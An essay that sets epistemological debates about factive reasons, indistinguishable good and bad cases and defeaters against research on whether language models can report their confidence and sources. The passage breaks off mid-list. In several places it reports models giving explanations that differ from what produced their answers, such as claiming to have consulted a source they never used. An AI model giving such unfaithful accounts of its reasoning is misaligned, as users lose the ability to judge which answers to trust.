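# Can a system report its grounds for outputs it cannot tell from errors?

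## The question, the terms and one example

People and language models, the programs behind chatbots, can say why they gave an answer and how sure they are of it when someone asks. These replies are self-reports, which are statements a system makes about its own reasons, sources or confidence. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, provides standards for judging self-reports, while psychology and, more recently, computer science provide tests. Self-reports are hardest to judge when the system could not have told its answer from an error.

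Suppose a language model says that Barack Obama taught law in Chicago and that he was born in Chicago. He did teach law there, but he was born in Honolulu. Suppose also that the model makes both statements because his name and the city often appear together in its training texts, and that when a user asks how it knows, it replies both times that it remembers the fact. This hypothetical case adapts an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which uses Obama and Chicago to show how one association can produce both a true sentence and a false one.

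The example raises three questions:

1. Is the answer right?
2. Can the system tell it from an error?
3. Does the report describe what produced the answer?

A model's answer can be true, its confidence can distinguish the answer from its errors or an error from its true answers, and its explanation of the answer can be correct. Any one of these can hold without the other two. For example, a model might correctly state that Obama taught law in Chicago, but with the same 95 per cent confidence it gives its mistakes, and claim that it looked the fact up in a staff directory when it consulted nothing. Only the answer is right. It might instead state that he was born in Chicago and cite the same invented directory, but with 20 per cent confidence, when its true statements usually get 90. The answer and the explanation are both false, but the low confidence distinguishes the error from the model's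 true answers. Or it might give the false birthplace with 95 per cent confidence, like everything else, and explain that it produced "Chicago" because the name and the city occur together so often. The explanation is correct, but the answer is false and the model cannot tell it from its true answers.

In ordinary English, nobody can remember that Obama was born in Chicago, because he was not born there. Remembering that something happened, like seeing that it is raining, requires that it be true, and philosophers call reasons of this sort factive. In this sense of "remember", the model's report can be true of the law teaching but must be false of the birthplace, even if nothing inside the model differs between the two cases. If "I remember" means only that the answer came from what was stored in training, the report is true both times, and it doesn't help a user decide which statement to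 believe.

### Evidence, justification and defeat

Evidence for a belief is whatever indicates that the belief is true, such as a footprint, a witness or a look out of the window. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a justified belief, roughly, as one strongly connected to the truth through evidence, grounds, reasons or a belief-forming process that indicates truth. Justified beliefs can be false. They can also be true by luck, as Edmund Gettier showed in 1963. In one of his examples, somebody with good evidence that Jones owns a Ford infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The belief is true and justified, but most philosophers deny that it is knowledge.

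A person can have good reasons for a belief without holding it for those reasons. A juror may have heard a confession and two reliable witnesses, yet believe the defendant is guilty because she dislikes his tattoos. Philosophers say that her belief has propositional justification (good reasons are available to her) but lacks doxastic justification (her belief does not rest on them). If she cites the confession when asked why she voted to convict, she gives a good reason, but her report is false because that was not her reason. The ground of a belief or an answer is what it actually rests on, whether or not that is good evidence. A model's training texts no doubt include sound accounts of Obama's years at the law school, but if the model answered "Chicago" merely because the name and the city so often appear together, then that association is the ground of the answer.

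Many arguments about justification use pairs of situations that the subject cannot tell apart. In the good case he is right, and in the bad case he is deceived or mistaken. In Alvin Goldman's example, a man called Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns that look real from the road. He happens to look at one of the few genuine barns and thinks "there's a barn". If he had looked at one of the fakes, he would have thought the same, falsely. He cannot discriminate between the cases, meaning that he can't tell that they differ or which of them he is in. For the model, the law teaching is the good case and the birthplace is the bad one.

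A defeater removes or weakens the justification of a belief, and it can do so in two main ways:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and then the owner tells her that there are no sheep in it.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the link between the belief and its ground. A visitor to a factory sees red widgets on the assembly line, and then the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may well be red, but their look no longer shows it.

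Obama's birth record rebuts the model's claim that he was born in Chicago but doesn't affect its claim that he taught law there. If a user instead discovers that the model answers "Chicago" to nearly every question about places in Obama's life, that discovery undercuts both claims, even though the one about teaching is true.

Mary and the factory visitor both learn of the problem, but philosophers disagree about cases in which nobody tells them. Some count the lamp itself as a defeater, while others count only the visitor's belief that there is a lamp. Whether the lamp would defeat his justification or only his knowledge depends on which view is right. This report uses "undiscriminated defeater", which is not an established term, for a defeating condition whose presence the subject cannot tell from its absence, such as a lamp that the visitor cannot tell from daylight.

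### How a language model produces an answer

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding, the simplest procedure, always picks the most probable token. If greedy decoding continues "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", then "Chicago" was the most probable next token. The procedure does not check whether the resulting sentence is true.

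The probabilities come out of a stack of layers, a dozen in the smallest version of GPT-2 and many more in larger models. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads the current vectors, computes something from them and adds the result:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is that layer's computation. Each layer consists mainly of two operations. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The hidden states are intermediate results that users never see, but researchers with access to the model can record them.

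Cheang and colleagues adopt a three-step account of factual recall from earlier research. Early layers add attributes of Barack Obama to the vectors for his name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the attribute that fits, which should be Honolulu if the prompt asks for his birthplace. A strong but misleading association can go through the same steps and produce a recall-driven error. In their experiments, the hidden states behind such errors largely overlapped with those behind correct answers. An unanchored error, by contrast, has hardly any association behind it. For example, a model with no information about any Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland".

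Researchers look for traces of truth or error in a model's hidden states with a probe, a simple classifier trained on recorded states. They collect a few thousand answers, mark each as right or wrong, and fit the classifier to predict the mark from the hidden state. If it predicts well on new answers, the states contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones, but the model may not use that information, as van Duijn and colleagues point out. An engineer with a probe might therefore spot errors that the model's own statements don't reveal.

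### Three kinds of self-report, and two measures

The self-reports of language models come as confidence, as explanation and as claims about source.

Confidence is the easiest to score. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) lists several ways to obtain it: a researcher can ask the model for a number, read the token probabilities, or sample several answers and see how far they agree. Only the first is strictly a self-report. The others are an observer's measurements, which can differ from the number the model gives.

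An explanation gives reasons for an answer. The model may write it after the answer, or before it as a reasoning trace. Either way, it generates the text token by token, like any other output. Nothing guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the answer.

"I remember it", "you told me" and "I looked it up" are claims about source. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested the simplest case, whether a model can tell if a word came from the user or from itself. In some trials the model received a pair of words and copied the second; in others it received one word and made up the second. When asked about the source straight away, all six models recognised their own words every time, since the word was still in the current exchange. When asked after a whole block of pairs, with two options to choose from, their average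 accuracy fell to 66 per cent for the user's words and 48 per cent for their own. In the delayed test, the models' confidence was unrelated overall to whether they were right. The six were open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families, so stronger systems may do better.

Calibration, one of two measures that recur in this research, is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers given at that confidence that are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the condition for perfect calibration as $\Pr(Z=1 \mid C) = C$, where $C$ is confidence and $Z = 1$ means the answer is right. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 80 per cent of the answers it gives at 80 per cent confidence are right.

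*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) as the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every correct answer receives higher confidence than every wrong one.

A system can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes a model that reports 90 per cent confidence every time and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave 52 per cent to every correct answer and 51 per cent to every error would have very poor calibration but an AUROC of 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. AUROC measures how well a system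 can tell its errors from its correct answers, and good calibration doesn't show that it can.

### A human precedent

Psychologists documented inaccurate explanations well before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a staged consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually all of them denied it.

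Another of their experiments comes closer to Obama and Chicago. Eighty-one students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide" for the detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mother uses it, or that they like the box.

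These reasons may all have been true, and for some students they may have been the real ones, since a tenth would have given the target answer without any cue. The experiment shows a gap in the group, but it can't show that any particular student was wrong. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had influenced them. These admissions don't seem to reflect insight, because the number of students who made them ranged from 0 to 244 per cent of the estimated number actually influenced, depending on the word.

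Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices from general theories about what usually causes such choices, and that even their correct explanations come from these theories. A report can therefore be faithful, meaning that it matches what the system actually did, without being grounded, meaning that the process it describes produced it. Nisbett and Wilson cite an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which subjects had to get hold of two hanging cords at once. The solution was to swing one like a pendulum, and Maier hinted at this by setting a cord in motion. When questioned, slightly less than a third of the subjects credited the hint. However, those who had first seen a useless decoy, a weight twirled on a cord, all credited the decoy and denied that the real hint had played any role.

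The evidence has weak points. The researchers acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence the subjects were no better than the subjects' reports. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stockings case concerns the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection targets the process itself. That may be an adequate defense of introspection, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to know what an answer was based on, because that person would want to know about the position of the stockings.

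Language models have since shown similar behavior. In a 2023 experiment that van Duijn and colleagues discuss alongside the human studies, the correct option always came first in the prompt's sample questions. The models followed this pattern in their answers, but their explanations generally gave other reasons.

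## Choosing a standard: can a reason justify if one cannot tell it from a counterfeit?

Henry is looking at a real barn in a town full of papier-mâché ones. Asked for his reason for believing it's a barn, he would say "I see that it's a barn," and he would say the same in front of a fake. If his reason must be one he has in both cases, it can only be that the thing looks like a barn to him. If his reason can be that he sees it's a barn, he has that reason only when he is right, and he can't tell when he is. Philosophers have argued for some forty years about whether a reason of this second kind, called a factive reason, can justify a belief better than its counterfeit does.

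### The deceived twin

The argument usually starts from a more extreme pair of cases. Bartholain (2023), in *Externalist Internalism*, calls the subjects Gary and Barry. Gary lives in an ordinary world where most things are as they look. Barry is his duplicate in body and experience, but a demon has always supplied Barry's experiences. When Gary enters a room, sees an open window and believes that it is open, Barry has a matching experience and forms a matching belief, but there is no window or room. Barry reasons as carefully as Gary and has never had a hint of the deception.

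Descartes used a demon to ask whether anybody knows anything about the world. Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen in 1983, and Cohen alone in 1984, used one to ask about justification, and philosophers now call their puzzle the new evil demon problem. It mainly challenges reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Barry's perception produces hardly any true beliefs, so on a simple version of reliabilism, his beliefs are unjustified. Cohen compared a careful victim of the demon with one who relies on guesswork and wishful thinking. Nearly all their beliefs about the world are false, but the careful victim still seems to be doing something right.

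That comparison shows that a deceived person's beliefs can have more or less merit, but not that they have as much as Gary's. Internalists about justification, who hold that it depends only on what is in the subject's mind or accessible to him, usually go further and accept what Bartholain calls the Equal Justification Thesis, that Gary and Barry have justification to believe the same propositions to the same extent.

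One argument for it appeals to what people can fairly be criticized for. People fault each other for missing what they could easily have noticed. In an example of Bartholain's, someone who searches the whole flat for sunglasses that are in her hair isn't justified in believing she has lost them. But Barry has missed nothing he could have noticed, so he seems to deserve no more criticism than Gary. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman reach the same verdict without appealing to criticism. On their view, called mentalism, a person's mental states determine what he has justification to believe, and the twins' mental states are the same.

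The argument from criticism suggests the general principle that if a subject can't tell two cases apart, his justification is exactly the same in both. This principle would settle Henry's and Barry's cases together, along with any other pair of good and bad cases.

### A hundred and one colour cards

Williamson (2014), in *Knowledge First*, argues that the principle is false whatever one thinks of demons. His argument concerns any long series of cases in which the subject can't tell neighbours apart but can easily tell the ends apart. Suppose 101 colour cards, numbered 0 to 100, run from a clear red to a clear orange in steps too small for the viewer to see. Let $J_i$ be the viewer's degree of justification to believe "this card is red" when he looks at card $i$.

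1. He can't tell card 0 from card 1, so by the principle $J_0 = J_1$.
2. He can't tell card 1 from card 2 either, so $J_1 = J_2$. The same holds for every pair of neighbours, which gives 100 equations, the last of them $J_{99} = J_{100}$.
3. If each number equals the next, the first equals the last, so $J_0 = J_{100}$.
4. But card 0 is plainly red and card 100 is plainly orange. He has excellent justification to call card 0 red and next to none to call card 100 red.

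Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. Sameness is transitive and being unable to tell things apart is not, so cards he can't tell apart don't always give him exactly the same justification. Somewhere between card 0 and card 100, his justification changes from one card to the next although he can't see any difference between them.

A defender might give up exact equality and claim that justification is nearly the same in cases the subject can't tell apart. Suppose that justification falls from 0.98 at card 0 to 0.02 at card 100. That is a fall of 0.96 over 100 steps, so at least one step must be 0.0096 or more. A rule that allows differences of up to 0.01 can fit this series and still put Barry within 0.01 of Gary. Williamson's argument therefore refutes the general principle without showing that Barry is much less justified than Gary. But the weaker rule has lost its support, because if it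 is unfair to hold a difference against someone who can't discern it, then it is unfair to lower the justification of the man with the cards by even 0.01.

### Same appearances, same justification

Internalists can avoid the colour-card problem by saying that justification is the same whenever things appear exactly the same, rather than whenever the subject can't tell them apart. Cards 40 and 41 may appear very slightly different to the viewer even though he can't detect the difference, so the principle no longer implies that justification is the same across every pair of neighbouring cards, and the chain breaks. Gary and Barry still have the same justification, because everything appears exactly the same to both of them.

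Williamson grants that this version escapes his objection, but he asks what reason remains to accept it. The appeal to appearances rested on the idea that a subject can't fairly be held responsible for what he can't discern, yet on the new version appearances can differ without his discerning it. An internalist might reply that people are fully acquainted with how things appear to them, even when they can't compare two appearances precisely. Williamson finds no basis for this in psychology. He reports that he becomes confused when he tries to attend to how things appear to him, and that the objects in front of him seem much better candidates for what he is acquainted with.

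Mentalists don't need full acquaintance, because they hold that mental states count whether or not the subject knows about them. Williamson replies that being inside someone doesn't give a state special standing in epistemology. A person can be depressed without being able to tell, and he doesn't see why such a state should determine what she is permitted to believe when the state of the room around her can't. Dropping experience and requiring only that beliefs cohere doesn't help either, because someone whose beliefs match Gary's but whose experience is wildly different would then count as equally justified.

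Bartholain finds another fault in the Equal Justification Thesis. Many philosophers hold that what a person can think about depends partly on his surroundings. Gary has drunk water all his life, but Barry has never encountered any, so on this view Barry's "water" thoughts are about whatever the demon supplies in its place. If so, the twins don't believe the same propositions, and they can't have equal justification for beliefs that only one of them can hold. They may also differ in attitude, since Gary remembers last summer and Barry only seems to remember it.

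Bartholain proposes the weaker Indiscriminable Justification Thesis. If two people can't tell apart their mental states or the easily accessible facts about their evidence, then they have equal justification for propositions they can't tell apart. To explain how this can be true of two people in different worlds, she imagines moving Gary into a computer simulation without telling him. Eventually his word "water" refers to something electronic, and his thoughts change with it, but he doesn't notice. Under the thesis, he is as justified in his new beliefs as he was in his old ones. She adds that a sceptic could use this equality to argue that since Gary has little justification inside the simulation, he has little outside it.

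The colour cards seem to threaten this thesis too. "This card is red" is the same proposition at every card, and nobody can tell a proposition from itself, so the 100 equations follow again. Bartholain raises a related problem with a colour series of her own, from purple to yellow. A viewer has to press a button whenever the colour changes while answering questions on another subject. The distraction makes him miss changes he would otherwise have caught, so the thesis implies that distracting him evens out his justification, which even internalists wouldn't accept.

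Her suggested repair counts only a categorical inability, one due entirely to missing information about the surroundings and not to poor eyesight, attention or judgment. Barry's inability qualifies because sharper senses wouldn't help him, but the distracted man's doesn't. Presumably the man with the red and orange cards isn't categorically unable either, because a perfect eye would see every step, so the repair would break his chain as well. The drawback is that an ordinary viewer may now have less justification at card 41 than at card 40 although he can't see any difference. The repaired principle depends on what a perfect observer could do, though it began with what one can fairly expect of a person.

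### Evidence as what one knows

Williamson gives up equality altogether. He argues that a person's evidence consists of all the facts she knows, whether or not they are about her own mind. Gary's evidence includes the fact that the window is open. Barry's can't, because there is no such fact, although it may include the fact that he seems to see an open window.

Part of the case for this view comes from science. The evidence for a physical theory consists mostly of publicly recorded measurements, and hardly ever of facts about what physicists are experiencing at the moment. If evidence had to be something that a deceived twin would share, these measurements could not count as evidence.

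Williamson argues that Barry could have less evidence than Gary without noticing, because people aren't always in a position to know what their evidence is. For all Barry knows, he is in the good case and has the evidence he would have there, but it doesn't follow that he has it. Barry also can't rule out that he is in Gary's position, whereas if Gary knows that there is an open window in front of him, he knows something that rules out the bad case, where there would be none. This holds even though nothing in Gary's experience would alert him if he were in the bad case.

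Williamson concludes that a belief is fully justified if and only if it amounts to knowledge. He grades beliefs that fall short of knowledge by how probable they are given what the subject knows. If $E$ is Gary's evidence and $p$ is "the window is open", then $P(p \mid E) = 1$, because $p$ is part of $E$. For Barry, the probability depends on how strongly the facts he does know, such as how things seem to him, support $p$. It might be high, but it is less than 1.

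Williamson says that Barry seems to have done nothing wrong because he has a good excuse. For all Barry knows, he knows that the window is open, and so for all he knows his belief is justified. Williamson thinks that philosophers who call the belief justified have confused an excuse with a justification.

### Is an excuse enough?

Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, reply that an excuse is too little. In Williamson's example, a competent surgeon kills a patient because a disgruntled laboratory technician has switched the labels on two bottles. The surgeon has an excuse for giving the drug, but not a justification. Cohen and Comesaña add a second surgeon, who kills a patient by carelessly assuming that the nearest bottle is the right one. Both surgeons wrongly believed they were doing the right thing, but only the first is excused, because his belief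 was rational. Likewise, someone who trusts a Ouija board may be convinced that she knows it will rain tomorrow, but this conviction doesn't excuse her.

So Barry's mistaken belief that he knows isn't enough to excuse him. The belief must also be rational. Cohen and Comesaña hold that this rationality is a genuine kind of justification, and that because it explains the excuse, it can't be the same thing as the excuse. A person can also have an excuse without having been rational, for example if the careless surgeon had just suffered a minor stroke, or if somebody misread her evidence because she was distraught at bad news.

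They also deny that Barry is less justified than Gary. Suppose two people shoot at a terrorist who is about to blow up a school, and one hits while the other misses through no fault of his own. The one who hit did better, but he was no more justified in shooting. Similarly, Gary knows and Barry does not, but both were fully rational to believe as they did. Rationality requires people to fit their beliefs to their evidence, so when the evidence is misleading, rationality will require a false belief.

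This last argument needs an account of evidence, which is what is in dispute. If evidence is what one knows, Barry has less of it than he thinks, and his belief can fail to fit it without his being able to notice. Someone who finds it absurd to call that irrational has a reason to reject Williamson's account of evidence, while someone who accepts the account will say that Barry reasons well and still believes more than his evidence supports. Cohen and Comesaña also object, whatever the right account of evidence, that if only knowledge is justified, then the answer to Gettier's question whether justified true belief is knowledge is trivially "yes", and the believer in his Ford and Barcelona example was never justified. They think that epistemologists can't have been that confused.

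Jessica Brown raises a similar objection in a 2018 book on fallibilism. Intuitively, a brain in a vat that scientists feed experiences is as justified in believing that it has limbs as a person with limbs is, and its belief seems to merit more than an excuse. In *A justification for excuses*, Littlejohn defends the view that justification is knowledge by distinguishing justified believers from justified beliefs. The person and the brain are both justified as believers because they have done everything one can ask of a believer, so Brown's intuition is correct about them. But only the person's belief conforms to the rule that one should believe only what one knows.

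Littlejohn borrows a pair of cases from writing on criminal law. Agnes uses force against a man who is attacking her. Bertrand, with similar information and abilities, uses force against a man who only looks as if he is attacking. Nobody should condemn Bertrand as they would a thug, but a bystander should help Agnes and stop Bertrand, because the innocent man has a right not to be attacked and Bertrand is violating it. His use of force is therefore unjustified, however good his reasons seemed. Littlejohn then argues that if justified beliefs justify the actions they make rational, Bertrand's belief that he needed to use force can't have been justified either, because it would have justified the force.

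Brown and others could reject that last link. Bystanders should stop Bertrand because they know something he doesn't, and this seems true whether or not his belief is justified. Littlejohn would reply that the innocent man's right puts a duty on Bertrand himself, who breaks it whether or not anyone is watching. He adds that "excuse" sounds too weak partly because his critics think of infants, the insane, or people under the influence of drugs. He calls these cases exemptions, since such people lack the capacities needed to answer for what they do. Bertrand has those capacities, and his excuse depends on having used them well.

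With this addition, the two sides agree that the careful victim has used his reason properly, that the Ouija board user hasn't, and that the careful victim's belief has still failed in some way. They disagree about whether his good conduct makes the belief justified. The conduct matters most to somebody deciding whether to blame Bertrand, while the innocent man has more interest in whether the belief was true.

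### A reason that one has only when one is right

Williamson's view requires him to deny that people can always tell what their evidence is. Epistemological disjunctivism tries to avoid this denial. The theory comes from the work of John McDowell, and Duncan Pritchard has developed it in most detail. In *Epistemological disjunctivism and factive bases for belief*, Pritchard (2019) confines it to the best cases of perception, where conditions are good and the subject has no reason to doubt them. He holds that in such a case the subject's support for believing $p$ is that she sees that $p$. This reason is factive, and she can know that she has it just by reflecting. The theory is called "disjunctivism" because, on his account, a subject has either this support or, in the matching bad case, support of another and much weaker kind.

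The theory is attractive mainly because it offers an answer to the sceptic. Lossau (2018), in *The Basis-Access Dilemma for Epistemological Disjunctivism*, sets out the sceptical puzzle as three claims that can't all be true. The first is that nobody has rational support that favours an everyday belief over the hypothesis of a deceiving demon. The second is that without such support, the everyday belief isn't rationally grounded knowledge. The third is that people have a great deal of rationally grounded knowledge. The Equal Justification Thesis makes the first claim hard to deny, because whatever supports Gary's belief supports Barry's just as well. Pritchard denies the first claim because he holds that Gary's support is that he sees the open window, which is incompatible with the demon hypothesis.

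Disjunctivists also point to how people talk. Smithies, reviewing Pritchard's 2012 book *Epistemological Disjunctivism*, gives the example of a traveller who worries that he has left his passport at home. His wife says, "I can see that your passport is in your shirt pocket." She wouldn't normally say that she seems to see it there. Smithies doubts that this shows much about her reason. Speakers usually take it for granted that their eyes are working, and fall back on how things look when challenged. Her remark might therefore be true and natural even if her reason is only how things look to her.

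Whether such a remark states the speaker's reason depends on what "reason" means, and Pritchard distinguishes three meanings. A normative reason is an objectively good reason to think something true, whether or not anybody believes it. Seeing a pig in plain view is a conclusive normative reason to think a pig is there, while glimpsing a curly tail is only suggestive. A motivational reason is what the subject takes to be his reason for believing. An explanatory reason is what actually explains his belief.

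Gary's normative reason, his motivational reason and the explanation of his belief are all the same: he sees that the window is open. Barry has at most a suggestive normative reason, that it seems to him that the window is open. But he has no idea that anything is wrong, so he doesn't take himself to believe on that basis. His motivational reason is that he sees the window, as he takes himself to do, while what explains his belief is that he merely seems to see it. Similarly, the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment who preferred the right-hand stockings gave other reasons for a choice that the stockings' position helped to explain.

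Pritchard takes the basis of a belief to be the reason that explains it, which he understands causally. On this view, Gary gives the actual ground of his belief when he says "I see that the window is open", but Barry doesn't when he says the same thing. Pritchard accepts that Barry therefore can't discover by reflection what his belief rests on. Internalists usually hold instead that the twins share a modest reason, which each can find by reflection.

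Smithies objects that common sense counts some false beliefs based on illusions as justified, just as it does some based on misleading testimony. Pritchard answers that people who hold such beliefs are merely blameless. Smithies replies with James Pryor's case of two brains in vats. The first duplicates somebody with well-justified beliefs, and the second duplicates somebody whose beliefs are unjustified through no fault of his own, perhaps because he was brainwashed. Both are blameless, yet their beliefs don't seem equally good. Littlejohn's distinction between excuses and exemptions would help Pritchard here, because the first brain has an excuse and the second has an exemption. Smithies could still say that this difference is what he meant by justification.

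### Distinguishability, basis and access

Pritchard's view that support can be both factive and accessible faces three well-known difficulties. One is the distinguishability problem. By hypothesis, Gary can't tell his situation from Barry's. But if Gary can know by reflection that he sees an open window, and Barry can't possibly see one, then it looks as if Gary can tell the two situations apart.

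Pritchard replies by distinguishing support that favours a belief over a rival from support that enables the subject to discriminate between them. His example is a zoo visitor who sees a zebra but couldn't tell it by sight from a mule cleverly painted with stripes. She may still know that zoos have little to gain from such a trick and a lot to lose if someone finds out. This knowledge favours "zebra" over "painted mule" without enabling her to pick out painted mules. So a person can know that one thing is the case rather than another without being able to discriminate between them. Pritchard says that Gary's factive reason favours the ordinary world over the demon's in the same way, without enabling Gary to detect demons.

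The zoo visitor, however, has information beyond the look of the animal, while Gary seems to have nothing further if he relies on reflection alone. His seeing the window favours the ordinary world, but he can't discriminate seeing it from only seeming to see it. A disjunctivist can insist that Gary is entitled to use the reason he has, and that only someone who already assumes equal justification would demand a separate check. The distinction therefore removes the contradiction, but it gives people who aren't already disjunctivists little reason to believe that Gary's better reason is accessible to reflection.

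McDowell may not be able to use this reply. The sceptic infers that, because we can't tell good experiences from bad ones, perception never gives more than a defeasible warrant, and McDowell wants to block that inference. According to *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* (2014), Pritchard's answer is incompatible with McDowell's conclusion, and the answer available in McDowell's own work rests on a mistaken conception of fallibility. McDowell would have to say either that we can tell the experiences apart or that the warrant is defeasible.

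The basis problem arises because many philosophers, Williamson among them, think that seeing that $p$ is simply one way of knowing that $p$. If so, saying that Gary knows the window is open because he sees that it is open bases his knowledge on itself. Pritchard responds that one can see that something is so without knowing it. Suppose a woman is looking at a pig in good light, but someone has convinced her that the scene is not what it seems. This misleading information is a defeater that prevents her from knowing that there is a pig. If she later learns that the information was false, Pritchard thinks, she will say that she did see that there was a pig, although she didn't know it at the time.

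That answer seems to make the access problem worse. If the woman could discover by reflection that she sees that there is a pig, she could infer that there is one, since nobody can see that there is a pig unless there is. She would then have learned what is in a farmyard by thinking about her own mind. Pritchard could have replied that the reason is available only to people who already know about the pig by looking, but that reply depends on the claim that seeing is knowing, which he has given up.

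His solution depends on the difference between seeing that there is a pig and believing it for that reason. The woman sees the pig, but she thinks her eyes are deceiving her, so seeing it can't be what leads her to believe there is one. If she believes it anyway, something else explains her belief, such as a strong wish for a pig to be there. So the factive reason isn't the basis of her belief, and reflecting on that basis won't let her conclude that there is a pig.

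Lossau argues that no disjunctivist who wants to answer the sceptic can solve both problems. If someone can have a factive and accessible reason without knowledge, she can gain knowledge of the world by reflection alone, which is absurd. If no one can, the reason seems to presuppose the knowledge that it should support. Pritchard's account of the woman and the pig avoids the first result, but it seems to do so by accepting that a factive reason supports a belief only where the believer also knows. Seeing can then occur without knowing, but it can serve as an accessible reason only when the person knows. Pritchard also isn't convinced that knowledge can't rest on a way of knowing. If he is right, the basis problem was never serious, but otherwise he still has to explain what the reason adds.

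### Two kinds of evidence, and reliable processes

Susanna Schellenberg tries to accommodate both sides by arguing that Gary and Barry both have evidence for their beliefs, but Gary has more. She argues that perception uses capacities whose function is to single out things in the environment, such as red squares or open windows. Gary and Barry both use these capacities, so both have phenomenal evidence, which makes it rational for them to believe what their experience presents. Gary's capacities also succeed in picking something out, which gives him factive evidence as well.

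Both halves of this proposal can be challenged. Schellenberg doesn't require the capacities to be reliable, or even to have ever succeeded, so it is unclear why using one should give anyone a reason to believe anything. A capacity with the function of detecting windows that had never detected one would seem a poor guide to windows. As for factive evidence, everybody agrees that Gary's success gives him an advantage, because he is in a position to know about the window and Barry isn't. But Schellenberg, like Pritchard, needs a further argument that this advantage also makes Gary's belief better justified. Without one, we would be counting much the same success twice, once as knowledge and again as evidence.

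Reliabilists judge a belief by how it was formed and how often beliefs formed that way are true, not by how the single case appears or whether it succeeds. Suppose that 98 of every 100 beliefs Gary forms by sight are true. A scientist then stimulates his optic nerve so that he seems to see a window that isn't there. If his false belief comes from his usual visual process, reliabilism can count it as justified. Macbeth, who sees a dagger because his own disordered mind produces it, may not have used that process. His belief can then be unjustified, even if the dagger looks as real to him as the window does to Gary.

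Reliabilism gives different verdicts on bad cases that feel the same from inside, and the difference doesn't depend on which beliefs are true. It also lets justification vary with facts that the subject can't detect, so the colour cards are no objection to it. Barry's case is harder for it. In his world even careful looking almost never yields a true belief, so a reliabilist who counts successes in the subject's own environment must call his beliefs unjustified. Some reliabilists instead judge the process by its record in normal conditions, which makes Barry's beliefs justified, but they then have to explain why a record in a world he has never lived in should count in his favour.

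### What each standard is good for

Williamson's argument removes the most general objection to factive reasons, but it doesn't settle whether they justify a belief any better than their counterfeits do. Disjunctivists make a stronger case that factive reasons could justify a belief better than that they actually do.

The choice of standard also depends on what one wants to judge. Someone judging Barry's conduct should use a standard on which he does as well as Gary, since he reasoned no worse. Someone who wants to climb out of the window needs a standard on which the two beliefs differ, such as knowledge or a good record in that environment. Pritchard's distinction matters when someone asks Barry why he believes in the window, because he can sincerely state what he takes to be his reason and still be wrong about what explains his belief.

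In the table, $p$ is something the subject believes from sight. In the good case he sees that $p$, and in the bad case he only seems to.

| Position | Good case | Bad case | Does "I see that $p$" give his reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same appearances, same justification | Justified | Justified to the same extent | No. In both cases his reason is how things appear to him. |
| Indiscriminable Justification Thesis (Bartholain) | Justified | Justified to the same extent, though perhaps in believing a different proposition | It can in the good case. In the bad case he may have only the fact that he seems to see that $p$. |
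| Justification as knowledge (Williamson, Littlejohn) | Fully justified | Belief unjustified; believer excused if he reasoned well | In the good case it states how he knows, and $p$ is itself part of his evidence. In the bad case it is false. |
| Rational justification (Cohen and Comesaña) | Can be fully justified | Can be fully justified | The position leaves this open. |
| Epistemological disjunctivism (Pritchard) | Supported by a factive reason open to reflection | Much weaker support; believer blameless | Yes in the good case. In the bad case it gives only what he takes his reason to be. |
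| Two kinds of evidence (Schellenberg) | Phenomenal and factive evidence | Phenomenal evidence only | In the good case it gives his factive evidence. In the bad case he has no such evidence. |
| Reliabilism | Justified if the process is reliable | Justified after a single deception of a reliable process; usually unjustified after lifelong deception | In the good case it roughly names the process. His justification doesn't depend on his being able to name it. |

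## Which unnoticed facts count against a belief

A belief can be true and well supported, and something its owner hasn't noticed may still count against it. Suppose a factory worker checks the colour of widgets by eye. They arrive in batches, some all red and some all white. A hidden lamp can throw a narrow red beam on them, and under the beam a white widget looks exactly like a red one. He looks at a widget, thinks "this is red", and is right. Whether the lamp takes away his justification or his knowledge depends partly on what he knows or could find out about it. Consider four cases:

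1. The lamp is on, and nobody could know that it is.
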